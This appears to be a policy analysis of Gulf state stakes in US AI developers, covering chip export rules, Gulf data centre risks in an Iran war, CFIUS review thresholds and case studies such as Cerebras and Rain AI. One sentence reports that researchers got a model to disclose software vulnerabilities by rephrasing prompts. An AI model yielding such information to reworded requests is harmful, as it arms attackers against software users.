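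On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not list, and said the department would monitor compliance. The quantities were modest. G42's was 7% of the UAE's annual allowance, and Humain's was 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it had said earlier that day it planned to buy, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO. Soliman thinks the decision mattered more as a precedent, because it created a legal route for much larger sales.

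The July 2026 rule moved the UAE well beyond those limits. It lets companies on an approved list receive advanced chips there without a licence, provided that the final recipient and every end user are also approved. The list includes OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Oracle, as well as G42 and its cloud division until at least April 2027. MGX is not on the list and still needs a licence.

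The rule makes it easier for American companies to expand in the UAE, but it removes a chance for officials to check each shipment. They could previously delay or refuse a licence if a data centre's security was poor, but now they mainly assess the company in advance. G42's deadline gives Washington another chance to impose conditions, but OpenAI and xAI have no similar deadline.

The UAE is the only Middle Eastern state with the new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, so Saudi Arabia's Humain must still ask for permission. Combs (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November 2026, so the terms for future purchases may have changed again.

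### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 made physical attack a real risk for data centres in the Gulf. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Their presence reduces the risk that anyone will seize the data centre but makes an Iranian attack more likely.

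Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE is redesigning the campus. Four of them said that officials would probably replace the single 5-gigawatt site with a network of data centres around the country. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead at the current site, with some added protection. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

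Spreading the campus across several sites protects it from a single strike but makes it slower and more expensive. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so they work best close to one another. Each extra site also needs its own power connection, backup generators and cooling, as well as its own guards and technicians, which gives spies more people to recruit.

A missile strike threatens model weights less than the service that depends on them, because it destroys computers without giving anyone their contents, and the developer has other copies of the model. OpenAI could absorb the loss of the first 200 megawatts, which equal 2.5% of the capacity it said it had secured by April. An Emirati hospital or ministry that relied on the local site might find the loss harder to cope with.

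The war made the Gulf more dangerous for data centres, but it also made it easier for the UAE to get chips for its own. The Emirati air force carried out dozens of strikes on Iran, and the UAE intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials then lobbied the White House again for better access to chips and got a warmer reception than before, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Washington was rewarding an ally for fighting, which does not mean it had found the UAE's data centres safe.

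On October 10 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, also attacked Saudi Arabia, hitting Riyadh's main airport, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300. Days later the kingdom postponed until 2027 its annual investment conference, where Humain's chief executive was due to speak. But the war has not stopped Gulf funds from investing abroad. In early November, funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

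### Comparing the developers

If Gulf investment reliably led to Gulf data centres, all three developers should have projects there. Only OpenAI and xAI are known to:

| Developer | First known Gulf state money | Gulf data centre |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, October 2024 | Stargate UAE, announced May 2025 |
| xAI | QIA, December 2024; Humain, January 2026 | 500 megawatts with Humain, announced November 2025 |
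| Anthropic | ATIC Third, 2024; QIA, September 2025; MGX by February 2026 | None known |

MGX's investment in OpenAI came seven months before the data centre but need not have led to it, since both probably grew out of an earlier relationship. OpenAI's executives began talking to Emirati officials in 2023 about whether there would be enough chips and energy for AI, according to WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026). MGX did not exist yet.

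Anthropic is the best evidence that a developer can take Gulf money without building data centres there. It has the same Abu Dhabi shareholder as OpenAI, but that shareholder's investment has not led to any known Gulf site. Amazon did the opposite, opening data centres in the UAE and Bahrain without depending on Gulf funds for capital. Cheap power, local customers and access to chips can attract a company whether or not a Gulf state owns its shares.

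Three developers are too few to rule out a weaker effect of Gulf money on where companies build. Gulf governments can offer capital, electricity and customers together, and a company that needs all three has more reason to accept them as a package. In early November OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi covering government, energy, investment and technology, while Gulf funds were considering investing in OpenAI's next round. Anthropic could more easily take Gulf money without building there, because Amodei had already decided against Gulf data centres and the company soon had plenty of other investors.

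Anthropic receives money from the Gulf and also sells its models there. It is not on the UAE's list of approved chip recipients, which is consistent with Amodei's promise not to build in the region. But the list does not show where Anthropic's weights are. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude and can import chips into the UAE without a licence, so one of them could run the model in a Gulf data centre that Anthropic neither built nor owned. They do not need to do this to serve a customer in Abu Dhabi, who can send questions to servers in another country. Anthropic could clarify where the weights may be held by publishing the countries in which it allows its partners to store them.

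## When American investment screening reaches these stakes

Export controls govern which chips can go to the Gulf, but a Gulf fund's purchase of shares in an American developer is a matter for CFIUS. Whatever the price, CFIUS can review a purchase only if it could give a foreign buyer control of a business or certain rights in a sensitive one. A fund could therefore spend $25 billion on Anthropic shares without CFIUS being able to review the purchase, though CFIUS could review a far smaller investment if it came with a seat at board meetings.

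CFIUS's powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. In 2018, Congress extended them to some investments that do not give the investor control. The Treasury implemented this change in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons*, published in the Federal Register in 2020. Those rules are now Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

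### Control

Control is the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the holder uses it. Under the *Control* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, these matters include selling the main assets, approving the budget, closing research facilities, dismissing senior managers and setting the policy on secret technical information.

Control has no fixed percentage threshold. In the Code's examples, a foreign fund with 7% of the votes controls a company if it can also end the company's major contracts, and a fund with 9% does if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. A fund with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for small shareholders, such as the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage.

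CFIUS also considers whether foreign shareholders act together or answer to the same state. If MGX and Mubadala's affiliate ATIC still held separate stakes in Anthropic, CFIUS could treat them as one Abu Dhabi holding, but the combined stake would be only about 2.4% of the company.

A stake of 10% or less of the votes falls outside control review, "regardless of the dollar value", if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions that are covered control transactions* and the sections that follow it. An older definition in the Code, *Solely for the purpose of passive investment* (2011), requires the investor to have no purpose other than passive investment and to do nothing inconsistent with it.

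Abu Dhabi created MGX to carry out a national AI strategy, so MGX could arguably fail this test. It would then lose an automatic exemption, but CFIUS would still have to find that a holder of 1% or 2% could decide important matters at Anthropic, which would be hard to show.

### Covered investments

CFIUS can review a stake without control only in a sensitive business. The Code of Federal Regulations recognises three kinds:

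- businesses that make, design or test critical technologies, such as a munitions plant
- businesses that own, run or protect certain critical infrastructure, such as a large oil pipeline or an internet exchange
- businesses that hold sensitive personal data on Americans, such as a credit agency with reports on more than a million people.

SpaceX belongs in the first group because American arms-export rules cover space rockets. OpenAI and Anthropic probably belong in the third. In one of the Code's examples, a device maker that collects medical information on five million customers qualifies even though a contractor stores the data. A chatbot company with millions of American users very likely holds similar information, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses.

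The investment must also give the foreign investor at least one of three things, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Covered investment* section lists:

1. access to the company's material nonpublic technical information
2. a seat on the board, a right to nominate a director, or a right to observe board meetings
3. involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

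Any one of these rights is enough, whatever the size of the stake. A 4% stake becomes a covered investment if the investor can send an observer to board meetings, or if a company that makes a critical technology has to consult the investor before licensing it to others. The rule does not cover investors from certain exempt countries, but in the cases below the Gulf funds are assumed to have no such exemption.

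The first trigger covers only "technical information", meaning knowledge needed to develop or make a critical technology, or knowledge about the design or weaknesses of critical infrastructure. The Code of Federal Regulations expressly excludes financial information about a company's performance. In one of its examples, a company tells an investor when it has finished a prototype but gives no technical details, and this does not trigger review. A Gulf fund could therefore receive Anthropic's accounts every quarter, and perhaps a notice each time a training run ended, without making its stake a covered investment.

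The definition leaves a larger gap if frontier models are not critical technology. A developer that counted as sensitive only because of its users' data could then show an investor how it trains its models, and that access alone would not give CFIUS jurisdiction over the deal.

### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. The *Mandatory declarations* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the parties to file in two situations, at least 30 days before they complete the deal. They can submit either a full notice or a declaration, a short form that should generally not exceed five pages. If they fail to file, CFIUS can fine them up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

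In the first situation, an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business, and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. The state's national and regional governments count together, so Abu Dhabi could not avoid the rule by splitting its holdings with the UAE's federal government.

When a manager runs an investment fund, the 49% test usually applies to the ownership of the manager, not the source of the fund's money. The outside investors in MGX's $49 billion fund would therefore not help it escape the rule. If Mubadala owned 60% of MGX's management company, the state would pass the threshold. If Mubadala owned 40% and G42 owned the rest, the answer would depend on whether G42, whose parent is Sheikh Tahnoon's private investment firm, counted as a state company.

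Any owner that qualifies as a parent counts as holding 100% of its subsidiary. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial interest* section, a government owns 75% of a company that owns 51% of the investor. The government therefore counts as holding 75% of the investor, rather than the 38% that multiplying the stakes would give. If the middle company owned only 49% and was not a parent, the government's share would be 36.75% and the parties would not have to file under this test.

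The second situation involves critical technology and has no minimum percentage. The parties must file if the investor would gain control of, or make a covered investment in, a company that makes such technology, and if the company would need an American licence to export the technology to that investor. The need for a licence depends on the investor's main place of business. The same test applies to the investor's large owners, and under the Code of Federal Regulations the holdings of a single state's agencies are added together.

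This test depends on whether a licence is required, however likely the government is to grant one. Most exceptions that let a company export without a licence do not remove the duty to file. The UAE's better treatment under the July 2026 export rule would therefore spare MGX this filing only if it removed the licence requirement for the technology in question, or used one of the few exceptions that do remove the duty.

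### Clearance and unreported deals

Parties often file voluntarily because clearance gives them what The National calls "safe harbour" protection. CFIUS can normally reopen a deal it has cleared only if someone gave it false or incomplete information or seriously broke a security agreement. A declaration, which is a shorter filing, may bring less certainty than a notice because CFIUS can reply that it is unable to reach a decision. The parties can then complete the deal, but CFIUS can still review it later.

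When CFIUS clears a covered investment, the clearance applies to the rights it reviewed. Suppose it clears a fund's 4% stake with an observer seat. If the fund later buys another 5% with no new rights, the second purchase is not a covered investment. If that purchase also brings the right to appoint a director, it is a covered investment. MGX could thus keep buying shares in OpenAI for years without a new review if none of the purchases gave it control or more access.

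CFIUS can also review a covered deal that nobody reported, even after the parties have completed it. Once three years have passed since completion, only the committee's chair can start a review. Parties therefore have a reason to file when the law is unclear, since an investor that doesn't file could have to sell its shares years later. But CFIUS can use this power only on deals within its jurisdiction, so it cannot order changes to a passive stake just because the buyer is a foreign government.

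### Three hypothetical stakes

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf state invests in a private American developer whose shares each carry one vote. The developer holds sensitive personal data, and the fund gets only the rights in the table.

| Stake | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, passive | No | No |
| 2%, with an observer seat | Yes, as a covered investment | Only if the developer makes a critical technology that needs a licence for export to the fund's country |
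| 26%, with votes | Almost certainly, because it could bring control | Yes, if CFIUS has jurisdiction |

The first fund could own 2% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, worth $26 billion at the first day's closing price, and remain outside review. It would move into the second row if the developer later let it send someone to board meetings, even without buying more shares. The purely financial investment that Amodei wanted would keep a Gulf fund in the first row, where no government reviewer checks whether it stays passive.

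A 26% voting stake exceeds the 25% threshold, but the duty to file applies only if CFIUS has jurisdiction, and holding voting shares is not one of the three triggers for a covered investment. If the developer's other shares were spread among many owners, a fund with 26% could probably block or decide important matters, which would amount to control. The fund might have no control if a founder held the other 74% and it had no veto or board rights. An investor that large would almost certainly want a board seat, however, and a board seat would give CFIUS jurisdiction.

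All known Gulf stakes are far below 25%. A fund would need about half of Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares to reach that level, because of the founders' special share.

### Purchases on the stock market

The rules treat stock market purchases like private ones. In one of the Code's examples, a foreign company buys 7% of a sensitive business on the open market as a passive investment, and CFIUS has no jurisdiction. Buying 7% of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $90 billion at the closing price on its first day of trading.

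Market purchases rarely trigger review because the buyer gets the same shares as everyone else and no private contract with the company. The same reasoning applies to MGX's purchase in the Anthropic listing, unless Anthropic separately agreed to give MGX access. It would also apply to a hostile government that bought a small stake through a broker. CFIUS is therefore poorly suited to limiting who profits from a listed developer.

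A Gulf fund can also invest through an American venture firm. That investment is outside review if the firm alone makes the decisions and the fund gets neither technical information nor rights in the developer. Loans are usually outside review too, but a loan that comes with a share of the profits or a board seat can count as an investment. In the Code's example, a foreign bank that receives dividends and one of fifteen board seats has made a covered investment.

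### Whether frontier models are critical technology

These rules treat a technology as "critical" only if the government already controls it in one of several listed ways. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical technologies* section includes weapons on the US Munitions List, items that the Commerce Department controls for reasons such as regional stability, and "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under a 2018 export law. Whether frontier models count as critical has therefore changed with export policy.

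In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list for the first time, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes. The new entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it excluded models with widely available weights and closed models less powerful than the best widely available ones. The most capable models of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were the obvious targets.

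The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the Code. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their exports against it, because the government has five years to pursue a violation. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in November 2026 (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), and the change took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

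Most of the known Gulf purchases took place while the unenforced rule was still law:

| Period | Export control on model weights | Gulf purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | No specific entry | MGX in OpenAI, ATIC in Anthropic, QIA in xAI |
| January 2025 to November 18, 2026 | In the Code, but unenforced from May 2025 | Later OpenAI and xAI rounds; QIA and MGX in Anthropic's private rounds |
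| From November 19, 2026 | Rescinded | Anthropic shares began trading that day, after MGX had bought in the listing |

None of this matters for a passive stake. If one of the purchases in the middle row came with an observer seat or access to training methods, the parties may have had to file. That would depend on whether the control was imposed for a reason that makes an item critical technology, and on how CFIUS treated a rule that another department had stopped enforcing. The GAO's decision concerned Congress's right to review agency rules and did not settle either point.

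### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a quicker method, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing their questions. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said rival models could find the same vulnerabilities.

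Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls completely on June 30, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The order restricted who could use the models and did not affect who could own Anthropic's shares.

The Commerce Department's export controls on advanced AI models still matter for investment screening because of their legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. The first was the department's power under the 2018 export law to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and CFIUS's definition of critical technology refers to the same section of that law. The second was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence,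 which would not by itself make a model critical technology.

On a plain reading, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were critical technology for those 18 days, because the definition includes technologies "controlled under" that section and makes no exception for interim controls. The order also required a licence for every foreign person, so the investor's country would hardly have mattered. If Singapore's GIC had signed a deal for an observer seat at Anthropic that week, it would have had to file just as MGX would.

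The main argument against this reading is that the order may have been unlawful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case of the department treating a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. If a court agreed, the order would be a poor basis for calling the models critical technology.

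The order probably did not require a filing for any known Gulf stake, since no Gulf fund is known to have agreed to buy Anthropic shares while the order was in force. It also would not have required one for a deal already signed, because the filing rules generally use the technology's status on the date of the binding agreement. In one of the Code's examples, a product that becomes controlled between signing and completion does not trigger a mandatory filing.

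Since the November rescission, frontier models have probably not generally been critical technology. A developer could still count as a critical technology business because of another product, such as an advanced chip it designs. But the June order suggests that the Commerce Department thinks it can change a model's status overnight with a letter to one company. A developer negotiating with a Gulf fund therefore can't be sure that the filing rules will be the same when they sign.

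A published control would make planning easier. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could set technical thresholds and place models that exceed them in a temporary category of its control list. If that made them critical technology, CFIUS could review any investment that gave a foreign fund access to a developer's training methods. However small its stake, a Gulf fund that wanted even an observer seat would also have to file before investing if exporting the model to its country required a licence.

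## What American reviewers have done with Gulf investments

There is no public report of CFIUS reviewing a Gulf fund's shares in Anthropic, xAI or SpaceX. That does not mean CFIUS approved them, because the law makes its proceedings confidential. CFIUS normally cannot even reveal that the parties to a deal have filed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025. The president must announce his decision if a case reaches him, but few cases do. Between 2016 and 2025, CFIUS received 2,263 notices of deals within its jurisdiction, and presidents made nine decisions.

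The silence about the AI stakes has several possible explanations. The funds may not have filed, because passive stakes fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. They may have filed and received clearance, perhaps with secret conditions. Or CFIUS may have asked a developer about a stake and then dropped the matter. An outsider could not tell which of these happened. Companies sometimes disclose a review when they sell shares to the public, but OpenAI is still private and has not had to publish a prospectus.

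Better evidence comes from four Gulf investments in related businesses, which became public through leaks, company filings or the buyers' own announcements.

### Prosperity7 and Rain AI

The smallest of the four deals had the harshest outcome. In 2022 Prosperity7, the Aramco-owned venture fund, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a Silicon Valley start-up that designs brain-inspired AI chips. OpenAI's Sam Altman was an early investor. CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to unwind the deal, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm. CFIUS would not comment.

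Only the president can order a sale, and CFIUS's statistics show no presidential decisions in 2022 or 2023. Prosperity7 therefore most likely agreed to sell rather than let the case go to the president.

Bloomberg connected the case to growing American resistance to investors with close ties to China, but did not report what worried CFIUS. Prosperity7's investment in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu cannot have been the reason, because it came a year later. The fund's rights under the deal are also unclear. Lead investors often negotiate a board seat or access to technical information, either of which could have brought the deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

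The case shows that a small investment can attract a review. The whole funding round was worth less than 1% of Humain's later $3 billion investment in xAI. It also shows that CFIUS will pursue a deal after it has closed, so a Gulf fund that quietly obtained an observer seat at an AI developer could lose its stake. But the case is weak evidence of how CFIUS treats passive stakes, because Prosperity7's may not have been passive.

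### G42 and Cerebras

The closest parallel to a Gulf stake in a frontier developer is G42's investment in Cerebras, a Californian AI chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. G42 agreed to buy more than 22 million shares for $335 million. G42 was also Cerebras's main customer, providing over 80% of its revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

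Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS that G42 would buy voting shares in Cerebras. They then changed the deal to nonvoting shares and withdrew the notice, NBC Miami reports. Cerebras maintained that nonvoting shares did not need clearance, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*.

Giving up the votes did not end the review immediately. On March 25, 2025, Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) cited five people familiar with the review who said it was still delaying Cerebras's stock market listing. American officials were worried about G42's links to China. Six days later, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, at least six months after it first disclosed the notice.

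CFIUS does not publish its reasons, but the rules suggest why nonvoting shares might not have been enough. As Cerebras's largest customer, G42 might have been able to obtain technical information, which can make even a nonvoting stake reviewable. G42 also had influence apart from its shares, because losing its business would have been disastrous for Cerebras.

Nonvoting shares may later gain votes. Cerebras's May prospectus (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares that convert one for one into shares with one vote each. If G42 holds that class, conversion would give it votes but little power, because the holders of another class, with 20 votes per share, would have about 99.2% of the voting power after the listing. CFIUS can prevent investors from gaining votes this way by requiring them to get approval before they acquire any new rights, as it did in some cases in 2025.

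The outcome suggests that CFIUS can accept a minority stake in a sensitive AI company, even from G42, if the stake carries no votes. That is encouraging for MGX, which has less history with China than G42 and is not known to be a major customer of any frontier developer. However, clearing one Abu Dhabi stake after months of questions does not show that CFIUS has examined the others.

### Aligned Data Centers

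MGX has also bought into American AI infrastructure on a far larger scale. It joined Global Infrastructure Partners, which belongs to the American asset manager BlackRock, and an investment partnership called AIP in buying all of Aligned Data Centers from funds run by Macquarie, an Australian financial group. The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion, including its debt. MGX co-founded AIP with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), so it invested in Aligned both directly and through the partnership. Kuwait's sovereign fund is another major backer of AIP.

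A stake in a group that owns an entire company can bring real decision-making power, unlike a 1% or 2% stake in Anthropic. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) explains that data centres can fall under CFIUS's jurisdiction for several reasons, especially if they store sensitive personal data or serve government and defence customers. A data centre's owner can also decide who enters it and which customers get scarce capacity.

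The buyers needed regulatory approvals and expected to finish in the first half of 2026. They completed the purchase on July 21, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP complete acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). There is no public report of what CFIUS decided. Buyers this experienced would probably not have risked a $40 billion deal without the protection of clearance, so CFIUS very likely reviewed it and either cleared it or agreed to conditions.

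If so, American reviewers have accepted MGX as part-owner of a company that could house AI developers' computers, and they would have little reason to object to MGX taking a small passive stake in one of those developers. But MGX bought Aligned with large American partners that can restrain it, and a data centre's owner may not have access to its customers' models. The deal is therefore weaker evidence of whether reviewers would let MGX see a developer's research.

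### MGX's seat at TikTok

In January 2026 MGX, Oracle and the American investment firm Silver Lake each acquired 15% of TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and affiliates of its existing investors were due to receive 30.1%, according to Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025).

MGX also gained a say in running the company. NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized* lists MGX's chief strategy and safety officer on the new board. Most of the seven directors are American, and Oracle stores American users' data. The new company promised safeguards for its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and software, according to the press release in UAE Preferred's *MGX joins Oracle and Silver Lake as managing investors in US TikTok*.

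The company was set up under an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2025, and CFIUS's role is unclear. TikTok has more than 200 million American users, so MGX's board seat probably brought its stake within CFIUS's jurisdiction.

The TikTok deal would be a weak precedent for an AI developer that wanted to give MGX a board observer. MGX was part of a group that reduced a Chinese company's ownership of TikTok, so even a sceptical official could see the deal as an improvement. At OpenAI or Anthropic, an MGX observer would bring a foreign government closer to sensitive information without reducing the influence of a more worrying owner.

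### The 2025 figures

CFIUS's statistics show that Emirati investors are among its most frequent customers. In 2025 it handled 347 transactions, up from 325 in 2024 but below the peak of 440 in 2022, Mondaq reports. Of these, 207 were full notices and 140 were the shorter declarations. The table gives the number of notices by the investor's home country:

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
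| UAE | 22 | 21 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Qatar | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 33 | 26 | 33 |
| Japan | 15 | 24 | 23 |

Companies often withdraw a notice and refile it to gain time, and the table counts each filing. If each deal counts only once, the top three countries in 2025 were Japan, the UAE and Canada. China ranked below Canada, which had only 15 notices in total, so more than half of China's 33 notices must have been repeats. The UAE ranked high on both counts, which suggests that its investors reached agreement with CFIUS more easily than Chinese investors did.

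A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 annual report* puts Emirati investors' total filings at 24, so about six were declarations. Eight of their filings involved companies that work on critical technologies. CFIUS does not name the companies, so the filings may or may not include MGX's 2025 purchase of OpenAI shares.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. CFIUS recorded no notices from Qatari investors in 2025, so QIA probably did not file a full notice for Anthropic that year, but it could have filed a declaration. CFIUS lists one Qatari transaction involving critical technology in 2025, which was probably a declaration because there were no Qatari notices. It could have concerned Anthropic or a company in a different industry.

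CFIUS almost certainly looked at PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts, which Senators Blumenthal and Warren opposed, but how thoroughly is unknown. Congress requires a yearly study of acquisitions by investors from countries that take part in a boycott of Israel, a group that includes Saudi Arabia but not the UAE. The 2025 study lists ten Saudi acquisitions with a total known value of $58.5 billion, which almost certainly includes the $55 billion Electronic Arts deal. CFIUS says it either formally cleared each deal in the study or put it through the checks it uses for unreported deals.

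Most deals that CFIUS reviews do not meet serious resistance. It cleared 67% of transactions in the first stage, which lasts 30 days for a declaration and 45 for a notice. It adopted conditions or other protective measures for 25 of the 207 notices, and the president blocked two deals. In seven more cases, the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not find conditions that would remove the security risk or because they rejected the conditions it proposed. CFIUS does not break these figures down by country, so it is unclear how often Gulf investors had to accept conditions.

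Some of the measures CFIUS used in 2025 would suit a stake in an AI developer. It barred companies from sharing certain technical information, restricted communication between companies and their foreign investors, and required approval before investors gained more shares or rights. Enforcing such measures is harder. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies made 40 site visits during the year, about one for every six.

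CFIUS also looks for deals that were not reported to it. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. A&O Shearman suggests that parties may sometimes be better off waiting for a formal request than filing as soon as CFIUS contacts them. A Gulf fund with a passive stake has even less reason to file voluntarily.

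### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program, its planned fast track for frequent investors, in May 2025. The National reports that the Treasury published a detailed proposal in February 2026 and expects the programme to start in early 2027.

CFIUS assesses a deal by considering the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the American business and the harm the two could cause together. The programme deals mainly with the investor. If MGX joined the programme and OpenAI later offered it an observer seat, CFIUS would already know about MGX's owners, directors and Chinese holdings. It would still have to establish which board papers the observer would receive and how much damage a leak could do.

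Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) lists the proposed conditions for the fast track. An investor must have submitted at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within 12 months. CFIUS must have approved at least one of them, or ended its assessment of a declaration without asking for a full notice. In the past five years, CFIUS must not have found that the investor gave it false information or seriously broke a security agreement.

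These conditions favour funds that buy whole companies or take an active role. A passive stake outside CFIUS's jurisdiction would not count towards the three deals, and it needs no review even if the fund is not a known investor. The programme would therefore change little for Gulf funds' existing stakes in AI developers, unless the funds wanted more rights.

The Treasury would also demand "verifiable distance" from China and five other adversaries. Neither an adversary government nor a company on certain American blacklists could own more than 10% of the investor or appoint one of its directors. None of the investor's directors or officers could be nationals of an adversary country. The investor could not knowingly use equipment from companies on some of those lists, such as Huawei.

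The investor faces no fixed limit on its Chinese holdings, but it must disclose its Chinese portfolio, any stake of 10% or more in a Chinese company, and the investments it plans for the next two years. The Treasury would then judge whether the investor was distant enough from China. Several of the fixed conditions cover the investor and its parent but do not mention sister companies. MGX might therefore qualify even if Lunate, another company in Sheikh Tahnoon's network, kept the Chinese shares it took over from G42's fund. The Treasury could still ask about Lunate, but it would have to know that Lunate was relevant.

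Supporters argue that a frequent investor should not have to answer the same questions every time. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible for investment security, says that already knowing the investor lets his staff concentrate on the deal's terms. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* adds that handling low-risk deals faster would free staff for dangerous ones. Some lawyers tell clients to allow five or six months for a review, and parties refiled about a quarter of the separate deals in 2024.

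Gulf funds have asked for a faster review process. They complain that reviews take too long and that CFIUS's decisions are hard to understand, according to *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (Martin, 2026). PIF's governor, Yasir Al Rumayyan, said in 2025 that his fund could invest much more in the United States without the restrictions. If he is right, a faster process could bring in more of the money the Gulf states have pledged.

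Investors would have to hand over a great deal of information, and it is not clear that the programme would make reviews much faster. Pilkerton told The National that it would not "formally change the timetable", and Sidley points out that the proposal does not promise fewer questions. Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 annual report key statistics and trends* notes that CFIUS has not published any evidence that the pilot saved time.

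The main security objection is that an investor can change after CFIUS has vetted it. A fund might pass in January, take on a Chinese partner in June and propose a deal in September. Regular updates would help, but the Treasury has not decided how often to require them. CSIS reports that some commenters on the proposal also wanted officials to verify investors' statements and map their business networks. Such checks would matter for Sheikh Tahnoon's companies, for example.

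Officials who know an investor well may also look less carefully at an unusual deal. CSIS warns that reviews could become political if CFIUS starts to weigh economic benefits as well as security. That would favour states that have made large investment pledges, including all three Gulf states.

The Treasury keeps the names of the investors in its fast-track pilot secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gulf funds are among them. It chose the investors partly for how often they file, so an Emirati fund is a plausible candidate. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering Gulf sovereign funds for the fast track.

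### World Liberty Financial and the independence of the reviews

In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The parties signed the deal in January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. The vehicle became the company's largest shareholder, and two senior executives who also held positions at G42 reportedly received seats on World Liberty's five-member board.

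On February 13, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, about the deal (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They said CFIUS did not appear to have reviewed the purchase or even known about it. They asked whether the parties had filed, whether CFIUS had given them special treatment, and whether Bessent had discussed a review with Trump or the White House. They also cited reports that the UAE had lobbied for the fast-track programme. The senators requested answers by March 5, but CFIUS's confidentiality rules limit what Bessent can say publicly about a filing.

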